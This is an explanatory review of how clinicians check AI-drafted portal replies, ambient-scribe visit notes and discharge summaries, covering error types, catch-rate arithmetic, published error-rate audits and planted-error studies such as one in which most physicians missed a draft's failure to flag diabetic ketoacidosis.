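# Clinicians catching errors in AI-drafted clinical notes and patient messages

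## How an AI draft becomes a signed note or a sent message

Since 2023, hospitals and clinics have used large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, to reduce clinicians' clerical work. The models draft replies to patients' online portal messages, notes of outpatient visits, and the hospital-stay summaries that go into discharge letters. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that clinicians face up to 20 patient messages and 50 minutes of inbox work a day, more than a third of it outside working hours.

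In these uses, a doctor, nurse or other clinician is supposed to read and correct the model's text before sending or signing it. This check is patients' main protection against the model's mistakes. The model's text is the *draft*, and the sent message or signed note is the *final document*. The *source record* is what the draft should agree with, such as the patient's message, the visit transcript or the chart.

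### Replies to patient messages

Nearly 90% of US health systems have a patient portal, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that live trials of AI-drafted replies have run mainly in the inbox of Epic, a widely used electronic health record, and have often used OpenAI's GPT-4.

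Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues describe a system of this kind that the university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, ran for 16 weeks in 2024. Each incoming message first got one of four labels: general, results, medications or paperwork. Each label had its own prompt, a fixed set of written instructions for the model. The software added the patient's message and selected items from the chart, such as age, allergies, medication list and upcoming appointments, and GPT-4 wrote a reply. The clinician saw the message and the draft together and chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply. Clinicians could not send a draft immediately, and the hospital required review before sending.

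In the hospital's audit logs, the median time from last opening a message to sending the reply was 153 seconds when physicians kept at least a tenth of the draft and 157 seconds when they began with a blank reply. The 153 seconds had to cover reading the message and the draft, any chart review, and typing.

A clinician reviewing a drafted reply sees the patient's message next to it, but has to open the rest of the chart, which is in the same software. The model drafts the reply from a small extract of the chart, and the contents of that extract differ by hospital. UW Health in Wisconsin included the patient's most recent clinical note, as Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024) report in *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers in responding*. A draft can agree with everything in the extract and still conflict with a test result that the extract left out.

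Once a clinician sends an AI-drafted reply, it becomes the clinician's own message. At UW Health, the reply goes out on the clinician's behalf, and patients get a general notice that AI may help with drafts, but individual messages carry no label. Other health systems add a line of disclosure to the message. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* prints an unedited draft from UC San Diego that ends with a statement that a named person reviewed and edited the message, though no one had yet done either.

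In California, the review also determines whether a message needs a disclaimer. Assembly Bill 3030 took effect on January 1, 2025, as the law firm BCLP noted in *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*. It requires clinics and hospitals that use generative AI for messages about a patient's clinical information to add a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human. Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message, according to the exception quoted in a chart of state laws by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024). The exception sets no standard for how careful the review must be. Violations by physicians fall under the state's medical boards, according to a summary of the bill by the Medical Board of California (2024).

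### Visit notes from ambient scribes

An *ambient scribe* is software that records a visit and drafts the note from the recording. Akron Children's Hospital in Ohio used one made by Abridge for 31,931 visits between June 2024 and February 2025. *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe on pediatric provider documentation* (Pelletier, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps, and Abridge had the chance to check that description for accuracy. The child's caregiver consents aloud, and the clinician records the visit on a phone. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, and a language model drafts a note from the transcript. After the visit, the clinician opens both the health record and Abridge's web page, reviews and edits the draft on the web page, moves the text into the record, and signs the note when closing the visit. The clinician can also read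 the transcript but doesn't have to.

In *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of the technology, Kuhn (2026) stresses that each stage works only from the output of the stage before. If the doctor feels a lump but does not mention it aloud, it will not be in the recording and cannot reach the note. In one workflow tested on simulated patients in *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System*, the physician avoided this problem by dictating the examination findings into the recording after the appointment.

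Mishearing is harder to catch because the error is also in the transcript. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of speech recognition on dictated orthodontic records in which an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day was transcribed as at least ten minutes. A note that repeated the ten minutes would match its transcript. The sound recording could reveal the error, but it may have been deleted. Products vary in how long they keep audio and transcripts, and the paper's outline of the workflow favors automatic deletion where appropriate. The clinician can still check the note against their own memory of the conversation while it is fresh.

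Clinicians may promise patients this check before the recording starts. In a consent script from the University of Calgary, the clinician says that they will review, edit and approve the note and remain responsible for checking it carefully. The clinician should have finished this check by the time they sign the note.

In the US, the meaning of a clinician's signature is set partly by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public insurance program for older Americans. CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) defines a handwritten signature as a mark that signifies "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation." Under its *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), a scribe who writes a note doesn't have to sign it; the treating clinician's signature affirms that the note adequately documents the care. CMS wrote that policy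 with human scribes in mind, but a fact sheet dated July 2025 extends the signature requirement to records that AI or dictation software has transcribed, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*.

These are payment rules, and the penalty for breaking them is a denied claim. Clinicians also have a wider professional and legal responsibility. Kuhn notes that they answer for the content of the notes they sign, however the text was produced, and that errors can affect later treatment, billing and liability. None of this shows an outsider whether the clinician read the note. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing – The AI Scribe*, a university compliance page, describes the scribe as "invisible to the payers" and lists among its risks a provider who does not truly review the note. It adds that metadata might show such a provider signing off very quickly.

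### Hospital-course and discharge summaries

A hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that tells why the patient came in, what happened, and how things stood when they left. The model drafts it from the patient's chart, or a large part of it. In the Epic tool that Groningen tested in 2025, GPT-4o received basic patient data, the problem list, coded clinical events and the clinical notes in date order. Laboratory results, vital signs and imaging findings reached the model only if somebody had written them into a note (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*). The study graded the model's text unedited. In routine use at the same hospital, the text appears in the health record as a draft that physicians must review and edit.

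An earlier version of the tool had to work around limits on how much text models could take in at once. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), one of whom was from Epic, tested it at NYU Langone Health in New York in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. One model summarized each long note. A second model merged those summaries day by day, then described what had changed from each day to the next. The tool produced the hospital course from the second model's output, and it often put events in the wrong order. Newer models can take in more text, so the workaround is no longer needed. The drafts now also cite the notes behind each fact so that a physician can look them up.

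In this workflow, the reviewer has access to the whole source record, but it contains far too much to check. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes the relevant facts as scattered across admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and test results. Several professions contribute to the record, and no single clinician can easily oversee the whole stay. Memory is therefore a weak check, as the person who signs may have seen the patient on only some of the days. To imitate working conditions, Small and colleagues gave resident physicians ten minutes with the chart of a four-to-eight-day stay and then three minutes to improve each summary.

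Signing a discharge summary carries the same responsibility as signing a visit note. But the summary goes to the clinicians who take over the patient's care, and they may have no other account of the stay to compare it with.

### Three kinds of error

In an invented visit, a man with high blood pressure tells his doctor that he stopped his water pill two weeks ago and feels dizzy when he stands up. The doctor does not listen to his chest.

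- An *unsupported addition* is a statement in the draft with no basis in the source record: "Lungs clear on auscultation." Many papers call this a hallucination.
- An *alteration* is a fact from the source record that the draft states wrongly: "He continues to take his water pill."
- An *omission* is a fact that matters and is missing from the draft: the note never mentions the dizziness.

O'Kane and colleagues use only two groups, hallucinations and omissions. Alterations should have their own name because the reviewer can find the correct information in the source record. Some alterations are specific to recorded conversation. Kuhn describes scribes that turn a clinician's question into something the patient reported, or a relative's illness into the patient's own. These sentences read well because only the attribution is wrong.

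Researchers study detection with two kinds of error. A *planted error* is one they put into a draft on purpose. They know where it is, so they can count how many reviewers found it, but the result depends on how closely the planted errors resemble those models make. A *natural error* is one the model made itself. Natural errors are realistic, but researchers can count only the ones that experts find. If the experts miss the same errors as the clinicians, those errors go uncounted, and the clinicians seem to have caught a larger share of the errors than they did.

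### Counting what gets through

The *catch rate* is the share of errors in drafts that the reviewer corrects before sending or signing. A *surviving error* is a draft error that is still in the final document. Reviewers can also add mistakes of their own, for example by mistyping a dose. Or they may raise a *false alarm*, which means marking a correct passage as wrong, and then "correct" it. For the sake of a single total, the formula below counts these new errors along with the survivors:

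surviving errors per document = e(1 − c) + i

Here e is the average number of errors in a draft, c is the catch rate, and i is the average number of errors that editing introduces.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 drafts contain 150 errors, so e is 1.5. Clinicians correct 90 of them, so c is 0.6, and introduce 5 new ones, so i is 0.05. The final documents contain 1.5 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.65 errors each, or 65 in total. Now suppose that a better model halves the errors to 0.75 per draft, but clinicians come to trust it and catch only 20% of them. The final documents then contain 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.65 errors each, the same as before.

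The catch rate is an average, so it can hide differences between types of error. The 150 errors in the first batch might be 60 wrong statements, of which clinicians caught 54, and 90 omissions, of which they caught 36. The overall rate is still 60%, but 54 of the 60 errors they missed are omissions. The formula also gives a misspelled street name the same weight as a wrong dose, so errors that could cause harm need a separate count.

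Clinicians discard many reply drafts. In the main study period at UW Health, they used 1,327 of 7,605 drafts (17.5%). A discarded draft leaves no surviving errors, but the clinician may have rejected it for its tone without noticing the errors in it. Counting every discarded draft as a success would therefore inflate the catch rate, so it makes more sense to apply the formula only to drafts that clinicians used. The values of e and c should also come from similar drafts and similar reviewers. Combining an error rate from one hospital with a catch rate for planted errors from another gives a rough guess at best.

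### Why checking differs from writing

Clinicians who write a note themselves decide what to include from what they know about the patient, while those who check a draft have to compare each sentence with a source or with memory. The amount of comparing depends on the kind of error. One passage in the source record is enough to show that the draft altered something, but showing from the record alone that a statement has no support requires searching all of it. A doctor who knows she never listened to the patient's chest can reject a statement that she did without that search.

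An omission leaves the reviewer no sentence to check. O'Kane and colleagues observe that the reviewer has to recognize what is absent, and Kuhn makes the same point about missing negatives and examination findings. The reliable way to do this is to work out independently what the note should contain and then look for each item. That takes most of the mental work of writing the note, which the draft was meant to save.

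Kuhn suggests that the quality of the prose may add to the problem, because a note that reads as if a clinician wrote it could discourage the scrutiny it needs. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. A low catch rate alone is weak evidence of this bias, because a reviewer with three minutes and a week of hospital notes will miss things whoever wrote the draft. Separating the bias from the lack of time requires a comparison in which clinicians have the same time and the same chart, and only the origin of the text differs. Small and colleagues came fairly close to this. Their residents edited AI-written and physician-written summaries of the same stays without knowing which was which, and senior physicians later rated the edited AI versions slightly worse on freedom from false statements. But the two sets of drafts contained different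 errors before editing, so the residents may have had more to catch in the AI versions.

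## How often the drafts are wrong

Published error rates vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The studies use different models and tasks, and they also count errors differently. Some researchers calculate rates per sentence, others per note or per product, and they disagree about how bad a passage must be to count as an error. The counts below are all for visit notes, the kind of draft researchers have audited most closely.

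### From sentences to notes

The 1.47% comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 wrote notes from 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations under 18 set-ups, mostly different prompts and workflows, which gave 450 notes. Fifty doctors checked the notes on a platform called CREOLA. For each note, two of them compared every sentence with the transcript and every sentence of the transcript with the note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The team had a commercial interest, as its first prompts came from its own product.

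Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) had no support in the transcript. Of these, 56 were "negations", many of which contradicted what someone had said, so the 1.47% includes altered statements as well as unsupported additions. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) were clinically relevant but missing from the notes.

Each note had an average of 3.8 omitted sentences and 0.42 unsupported ones, a ratio of nine to one. The two percentages differ by only a little more than a factor of two because omissions are counted against the transcript, which had about 110 sentences, and unsupported sentences against the note, which had 29.

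Converting a per-sentence rate into the share of notes with at least one error requires an assumption about how the errors are spread. If each of a note's n sentences has the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, then:

share of notes with an error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0147 and n = 29, the formula gives at least one unsupported sentence in 35% of notes. The share is lower if errors cluster, and would be 21% if each faulty note had two unsupported sentences. It cannot exceed 42%, which would require all 191 unsupported sentences to be in different notes. The same formula gives at least one omission in 98% of notes, and at least one "major" omission, which could change the patient's diagnosis or management, in 47%. The advertised error rate for one set of notes could therefore be 1.47% (sentences that are unsupported), 35% (notes with an unsupported sentence) or 98%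 (notes with an omission).

The pooled rate also mixes good set-ups with bad ones. One workflow, which extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 unsupported sentences in just 25 notes. One of the two best set-ups produced three unsupported sentences, no major omissions and 54 minor omissions. The team got that result by repeatedly revising its prompts and testing them on the same small set of consultations, so the set-up might do worse on new ones.

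### What physicians noticed in their own notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot using real visits at UC Davis Health in California. Thirty-one physicians volunteered to use an ambient scribe in July and August 2024. It drafted 7,545 notes, and the physicians rated 356 of them. The team had asked each physician for 20 ratings, but most did fewer.

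For each draft, the physician answered four questions and graded any error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm). Physicians said 18% of drafts left out something they would have included without the AI. They reported made-up information in 11.5% and bias in 1.1%. In 9.3%, they found something from the visit that the scribe had misattributed or included by accident.

These percentages overlap because one draft can have several kinds of error. A perfect quality score was given to 242 drafts, and the other 114 (32%) had at least one error that the physician considered more than negligible. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error scored 4 or 5. One of them added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

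The physicians typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, and their ratings were not checked against transcripts. A physician who would miss an error when signing could easily miss it when rating too. The 32% is the share of drafts in which physicians noticed something wrong, so a catch rate based on it would be too high.

### A census of three scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, used language models to search for errors much more exhaustively. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and got 565 notes. The consultations were 57 recordings of UK clinicians with actors as patients, 45 simulated US visits and 40 scenarios that the team wrote.

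The count had three steps:

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular type of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. The same model's importance ratings removed all but 5,898 of them.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each compared these candidates with the full note and transcript, under instructions to reject any candidate that they could defensibly reject. A third model settled splits.

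The panel upheld 618 candidate errors. Some were repeats, and the team estimates that the 618 represent about 265 distinct errors. Errors appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

Many of the errors would matter to the next clinician. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Two of the scribes documented physical examinations for consultations held by telephone.

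The scribes had no access to a patient record, so they sometimes invented details that a record would have supplied. One note named a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Others turned "yesterday" into a calendar date. Excluding invented identity details and dates, 24.8% of notes still had an error. This figure can't predict the error rate for scribes connected to a health record, because nobody knows which errors the record would have prevented. The rate also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the UK recordings and 13.5% for ten scenarios whose author did not know what kinds of error the study targeted.

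Two clinicians checked samples of candidate errors without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. A physician author confirmed 20 of 21 upheld errors, and a clinician with no other role in the study confirmed 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in the samples to be genuine, accepting 45 of 46 items overall. This check doesn't show whether nearly all the flagged errors were real or clinicians tend to agree when asked to confirm a flag.

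The authors work for Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools. They urge buyers to ask vendors how they measured error rates, and that advice suits Composo's business. But the team used none of Composo's commercial products in the count, and it released its prompts and all 618 findings with evidence from the transcripts. It withheld the scribes' names and the notes, so outsiders can rerun the method but can't check the figures for each product.

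### How much the reviewer's instructions matter

The most useful part of the census for interpreting other studies is an experiment on how errors are counted. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, this time with a lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

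| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Every row used the same notes and candidates. Changing the instruction raised the share of notes judged faulty from about a quarter to nearly all, and changing the model under the same strict instruction doubled the share. Another vendor's research team, which Fox and colleagues cite, cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by treating reasonable clinical inferences as supported.

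The census's 31.3% is probably close to UC Davis's 32% by coincidence, because the two studies used different scribes, consultations and definitions of an error. A modest change in how strictly either study defined an error would have widened the gap between the two figures.

A strict rule also changes which errors appear in the count. The panel upheld 32.2% of candidates involving a wrong dose or measurement but only 6.1% of the omissions. Unlike a wrong dose, an omission is an error only if the missing fact belonged in the note. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, though perhaps not where a reader would look. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in the census, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers, but this gap doesn't show that the newer scribes leave out less.

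How strictly errors are counted also affects the catch rate. In the 115 notes, the panel upheld 134 errors, and the lenient reviewer upheld the same 134 plus 889 more. Both counts include some repeats. If clinicians had corrected 100 of the 134 and nothing else, their catch rate would be 75% by the strict count and 10% by the lenient one. A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states its rule for counting errors.

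### Clinicians at 6.2%, an automated reviewer at 24.4%

Fox and colleagues describe a preprint by Bergman and colleagues (2026) that tested an AI scribe on 385 simulated consultations in five countries. All its authors are affiliated with the scribe's vendor. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the AI-written notes, while a calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

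The 6.2% figure is right only if the clinicians found nearly every faulty note and the automated reviewer raised many false alarms. If the automated reviewer flagged every note the clinicians flagged, about three quarters of the notes it flagged would have to be free of real errors.

The 24.4% figure is right only if nearly all the notes that the automated reviewer flagged contain real errors and it missed very few faulty notes, or if its false alarms and misses happened to cancel out. If the figure is right, the clinicians would have overlooked about three in four of the faulty notes, even though their task was to find errors.

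Both figures could be too low if the clinicians and the software missed the same errors. Both could also be correct under different definitions of an error, if the clinicians counted only those they thought worth correcting. The 6.2% is best read as a minimum for all the errors present, because people who check unaided are more likely to miss errors than to report ones that aren't there. The 24.4% could be too high or too low.

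Asking more clinicians may not settle the matter. In a second preprint from the same group, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A better test would show clinicians the flagged passages next to the transcript, mixed with false flags on passages known to be correct. If they rejected the false flags and accepted the rest, that would support the higher figure. The census could not serve as this test because its decoys were candidate errors that had been rejected, and many of those may have been real.

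### Counting products

The best-known figures from Ontario are the shares of AI scribe products that made errors. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, gave bidding vendors the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the notes each scribe produced. The Auditor General of Ontario later reviewed the assessors' comments on the 20 approved vendors in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). All 20 scribes had made an error. Nine fabricated information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

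The report says that 17 of the 20 scribes (85%) missed mental health details in at least one of their two tests, and that six of those missed them in both. The details were therefore missing from 23 of the 40 notes (58%). The report doesn't give the number of scribes that recorded wrong drugs in both tests, so that error could have affected anywhere from 12 to 24 notes (30% to 60%).

A per-product error rate also rises with the number of notes tested per product. If each note independently had the census's 31.3% chance of containing an error, 53% of products would fail at least once in two notes, and 98% would in ten.

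Two recordings are also a very small sample of medical conversation, and one hard-to-hear drug name might account for all 12 drug errors. The results could be too favorable because the vendors produced their notes offline. They attested that the notes were unedited, but the auditor points out that they could have processed the recordings several times. They had limited reason to do so, as accuracy counted for 4% of the total score and had no minimum.

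### Comparisons with notes by clinicians

An error rate for drafts doesn't show whether clinicians would have done better without them. Researchers from the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US veterans, compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five simulated visits, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* (2026). Both groups worked from audio recordings. Six raters scored each note without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it, according to NEJM Clinician. Human notes scored higher in all five cases. The largest gap was in a case of acute back pain, where human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes scored 20.3, HealthDay reports. The AI scribes did worst on thoroughness, organization and usefulness.

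Such a score can't be turned into an error rate, since a clear and complete note may still contain a wrong dose. The scale may also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note on the original version of the scale were almost unrelated. Averaging six raters' scores reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

Human notes also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison of notes from the same visits, in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. If those figures are roughly right, much of the error rate in AI drafts would remain if physicians wrote the notes themselves. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a 2025 survey of British GPs, 32% of 141 scribe users said that errors occurred often or always, but 55% rated the output better than their standard notes.

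Patients see the notes after any review. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) collected 44 accounts from people who chose to respond, several of whom had found errors that a professional had missed. One of them, a health professional, noticed a wrong diagnosis in their own summary. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports another case from Healthwatch England, in which a scribe dropped "null" from "null demyelination", turning a negative test result into a positive one.

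These surviving errors show that some mistakes get past the clinician, but not how many, because nobody knows how many notes the 44 people had read or how many errors they overlooked. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make records more or less accurate. An earlier survey for the watchdog, not specific to AI, found that one in four adults had spotted errors in their NHS records, according to Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*. Patients may also be unable to tell which errors came from a scribe. In Healthwatch's 2026 poll, nearly 90% of people with a recent appointment were not aware of any scribe being used, either because there was none or because nobody had told them.

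## Planted errors in drafts of patient messages

Audits differ on how many errors occur naturally in AI drafts. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* by planting errors in drafts and testing whether physicians caught them.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

The team came from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory. It recruited 20 practicing primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The physicians worked at 13 clinical sites, as PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* adds. Each of them reviewed and edited AI-written replies to 18 common portal messages, then "sent" the replies to fictitious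 patients. Four of the 18 drafts had a serious fault:

- One had a typo in the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One answered a message about a child with general information on stomach viruses. The child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic.

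Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis. Overall, the physicians missed the error in at least 54 of 80 draft reviews, or about two thirds. One physician corrected all four drafts, while the other 19 each sent at least one reply containing an error.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so for each error at least four must have edited the draft and still sent the error. A hospital that assumed every edited draft had been checked would have counted these drafts as successes.

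The researchers judged the physicians by the replies they sent, so a "miss" is an error that the physician did not correct. Some physicians may have seen the typo and decided the patient would understand. That explanation is much less plausible for the blood clot and the ketoacidosis, because those patients needed urgent care.

### What a sample of this size can establish

Five of the 20 physicians (25%) caught the ketoacidosis error, but the rate among all similar physicians could be quite different. One common way to calculate a 95% confidence interval, Wilson's method, is to keep every possible true rate p for which the observed 25% lies within 1.96 standard errors:

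|0.25 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20)

The values of p that satisfy this run from about 11% to 47%. For an error that seven of the 20 physicians caught, the interval would be 18% to 57%. These intervals overlap too much to rank the study's four errors by difficulty.

Pooling the four errors gives about 26 catches in 80 chances, with an interval of roughly 23% to 43%. This narrower range treats the 80 chances as independent, though each physician contributed four. It also doesn't account for the small number of errors. Four different errors, including a wrong dose or a misread test result, might have produced a very different catch rate, and recruiting more physicians would not have reduced that uncertainty.

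The one physician who corrected all four errors may have been unusually careful, or lucky. If each physician had an independent one-in-three chance of catching each error, the probability of catching all four would be (1/3)⁴ = 1/81, or 1.2%. The chance that at least one of 20 physicians would do so is 1 − (80/81)²⁰, or about 22%. Under the same assumption, 98.8% of physicians would send at least one error. The finding that "all but one" did so adds almost nothing to the average miss rate of two thirds, though it sounds worse.

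The totals could also describe very different groups of reviewers. Nearly everyone could have checked a little and caught one or two errors, but the totals would also allow 11 of the 20 to have caught nothing and the other nine about three each. A hospital would want to know which happened, because it could retrain or assist a minority of careless reviewers but would need to change the task if all reviewers shared the weakness.

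### Trust in the drafts

In a survey after the task, 95% of the 20 physicians said the drafts were helpful, 90% trusted them, 80% said they reduced mental workload, 75% thought they were safe to use and 70% thought they were accurate. Nineteen of the physicians had just sent a message containing an error, including at least 14 of the 15 who thought the drafts were safe. At least four trusted the drafts without agreeing that they were accurate.

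These answers are understandable, because most of the drafts contained no planted error and a physician who noticed nothing wrong had no reason to rate them poorly. But this also means a hospital can't treat its clinicians' satisfaction with a drafting tool as evidence that they are catching its mistakes.

Biro and colleagues suggest several reasons why physicians missed the errors. One is complacency. People watch a system less closely when it is usually right, so the many sound drafts "may have resulted in vigilance decrement". They also suggest automation bias, workload and burnout, as well as confirmation bias, in which a physician assumes that the draft agrees with their own view, and functional fixedness, in which a plausible answer stops them from thinking of other diagnoses.

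The experiment could not test any of these explanations, because all the physicians reviewed AI drafts of the same 18 messages under the same conditions. Testing complacency would require varying how often the drafts are wrong, testing workload would require varying the length of the queue, and testing automation bias would require human-written drafts for comparison. The survey also can't show whether trust in the drafts is related to missed errors, because only two physicians did not say they trusted the drafts and only one missed no errors, which is too little variation.

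Lack of knowledge is a simpler explanation, and the study's design can't rule it out. A physician who had not kept up with the vaccine schedule would approve the outdated advice no matter who had written it.

### The missing control arm

The simulation had no control arm in which physicians answered the same messages without a draft. It can therefore show how often physicians caught errors in drafts, but not whether the drafts made their replies worse. For example, if 15 of the 20 physicians would have mistaken the child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug after reading the message alone, the draft did no harm. If all 20 would have sent the child to an emergency department, the draft caused all 15 failures.

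Attributing every miss to the draft therefore overstates the harm unless physicians working alone would have made no mistakes. The four faulty drafts are also only part of the picture, because some of the sound drafts may have prevented mistakes that physicians would have made on their own. A fair comparison needs the rate of bad replies under three conditions: with no draft, with a correct draft and with a faulty one. If f is the share of drafts that are faulty, then:

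bad replies with drafts = f × (rate with a faulty draft) + (1 − f) × (rate with a correct draft)

These two examples assume that 4 in 18 drafts are faulty and that 67% of faulty drafts lead to bad replies, roughly as in the simulation. The other starting rates are invented. If physicians write a bad reply 20% of the time on their own and 5% of the time when they start from a correct draft, the overall rate with drafts is 18.8%, slightly better than without them. If those rates are instead 5% and 2%, the overall rate with drafts is 16.4%, more than three times as high as without them. The miss rate is 67% in both cases, so a clinic can't use it alone to decide whether to turn the tool on.

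A small experiment at an eye hospital in India did include replies written without a draft. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model how to revise its draft. Other doctors in the study then rated the answers without knowing how they were written. They rarely rated an answer as harmful, but did so 14 times for answers written from scratch, seven times for drafts edited by a doctor and five times for drafts the model revised on a doctor's instructions.

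So doctors also make errors without a draft, and on these questions the drafts seem to have helped. Part of the advantage may be due to length, since answers from scratch averaged 90 characters and edited ones 335, and raters could easily have marked down the shorter answers for what they left out. The questions were also general and needed no patient chart, and the doctors found most of the drafts accurate. The experiment therefore shows the average effect of mostly good drafts, but provides little evidence about how doctors handle a dangerous one.

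The doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly. One said he had left in advice to wait one week before a "head bath", although he would have told the patient to wait two, because the draft was "not completely wrong". A researcher who saw only the sent reply could not have told this deliberate choice from an oversight.

Studies of AI advice on diagnosis also supply parts of the comparison. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians dermatology questions. Each physician answered alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could change their own. The 736 pairs of answers came out as follows:

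| Physician's answer alone | Right after seeing the model's answer | Wrong after seeing the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 |

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answer. This overall gain doesn't show that, while the model's answer led them to correct 110 mistakes, they also changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. They gave 128 wrong final answers in total, and the remaining 105 had been wrong from the start. The researchers could separate the new errors from the existing ones only because they had also recorded the physicians' initial answers.

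These numbers don't apply to message drafts. The physicians had answered before they saw the model's answer, which probably made them harder to sway than someone who reads a draft before forming a view. Even so, when they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer only 64.6% of the time.

Two experiments that planted errors in diagnostic advice had comparison groups, though not of unaided physicians. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to get either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious planted errors. Those given the faulty suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

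*Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review, describes the other experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

Both experiments are good evidence that wrong advice can cause wrong decisions, which the simulation with patient messages could not establish. But if correct advice helps, comparing faulty advice with correct advice overstates the harm of faulty advice relative to no advice, because the difference also includes the benefit of correct advice.

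### A simulated inbox with many faulty drafts

The simulated setting could have biased the catch rate in either direction, but two differences from real practice may have made it too low. The patients were fictitious, so a missed emergency hurt nobody, and the physicians may have read less carefully than they would at work. They also knew nothing about these patients beyond what the exercise gave them, and a doctor who has treated a child for years might think of diabetes sooner than one reading about a stranger.

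On the other hand, the physicians had agreed to take part in a study, and their task was to review and edit. At work, they answer messages between visits or late in the evening, and nobody is watching them. This difference would make the simulation's results too optimistic, and there is no good way to tell which influence is larger.

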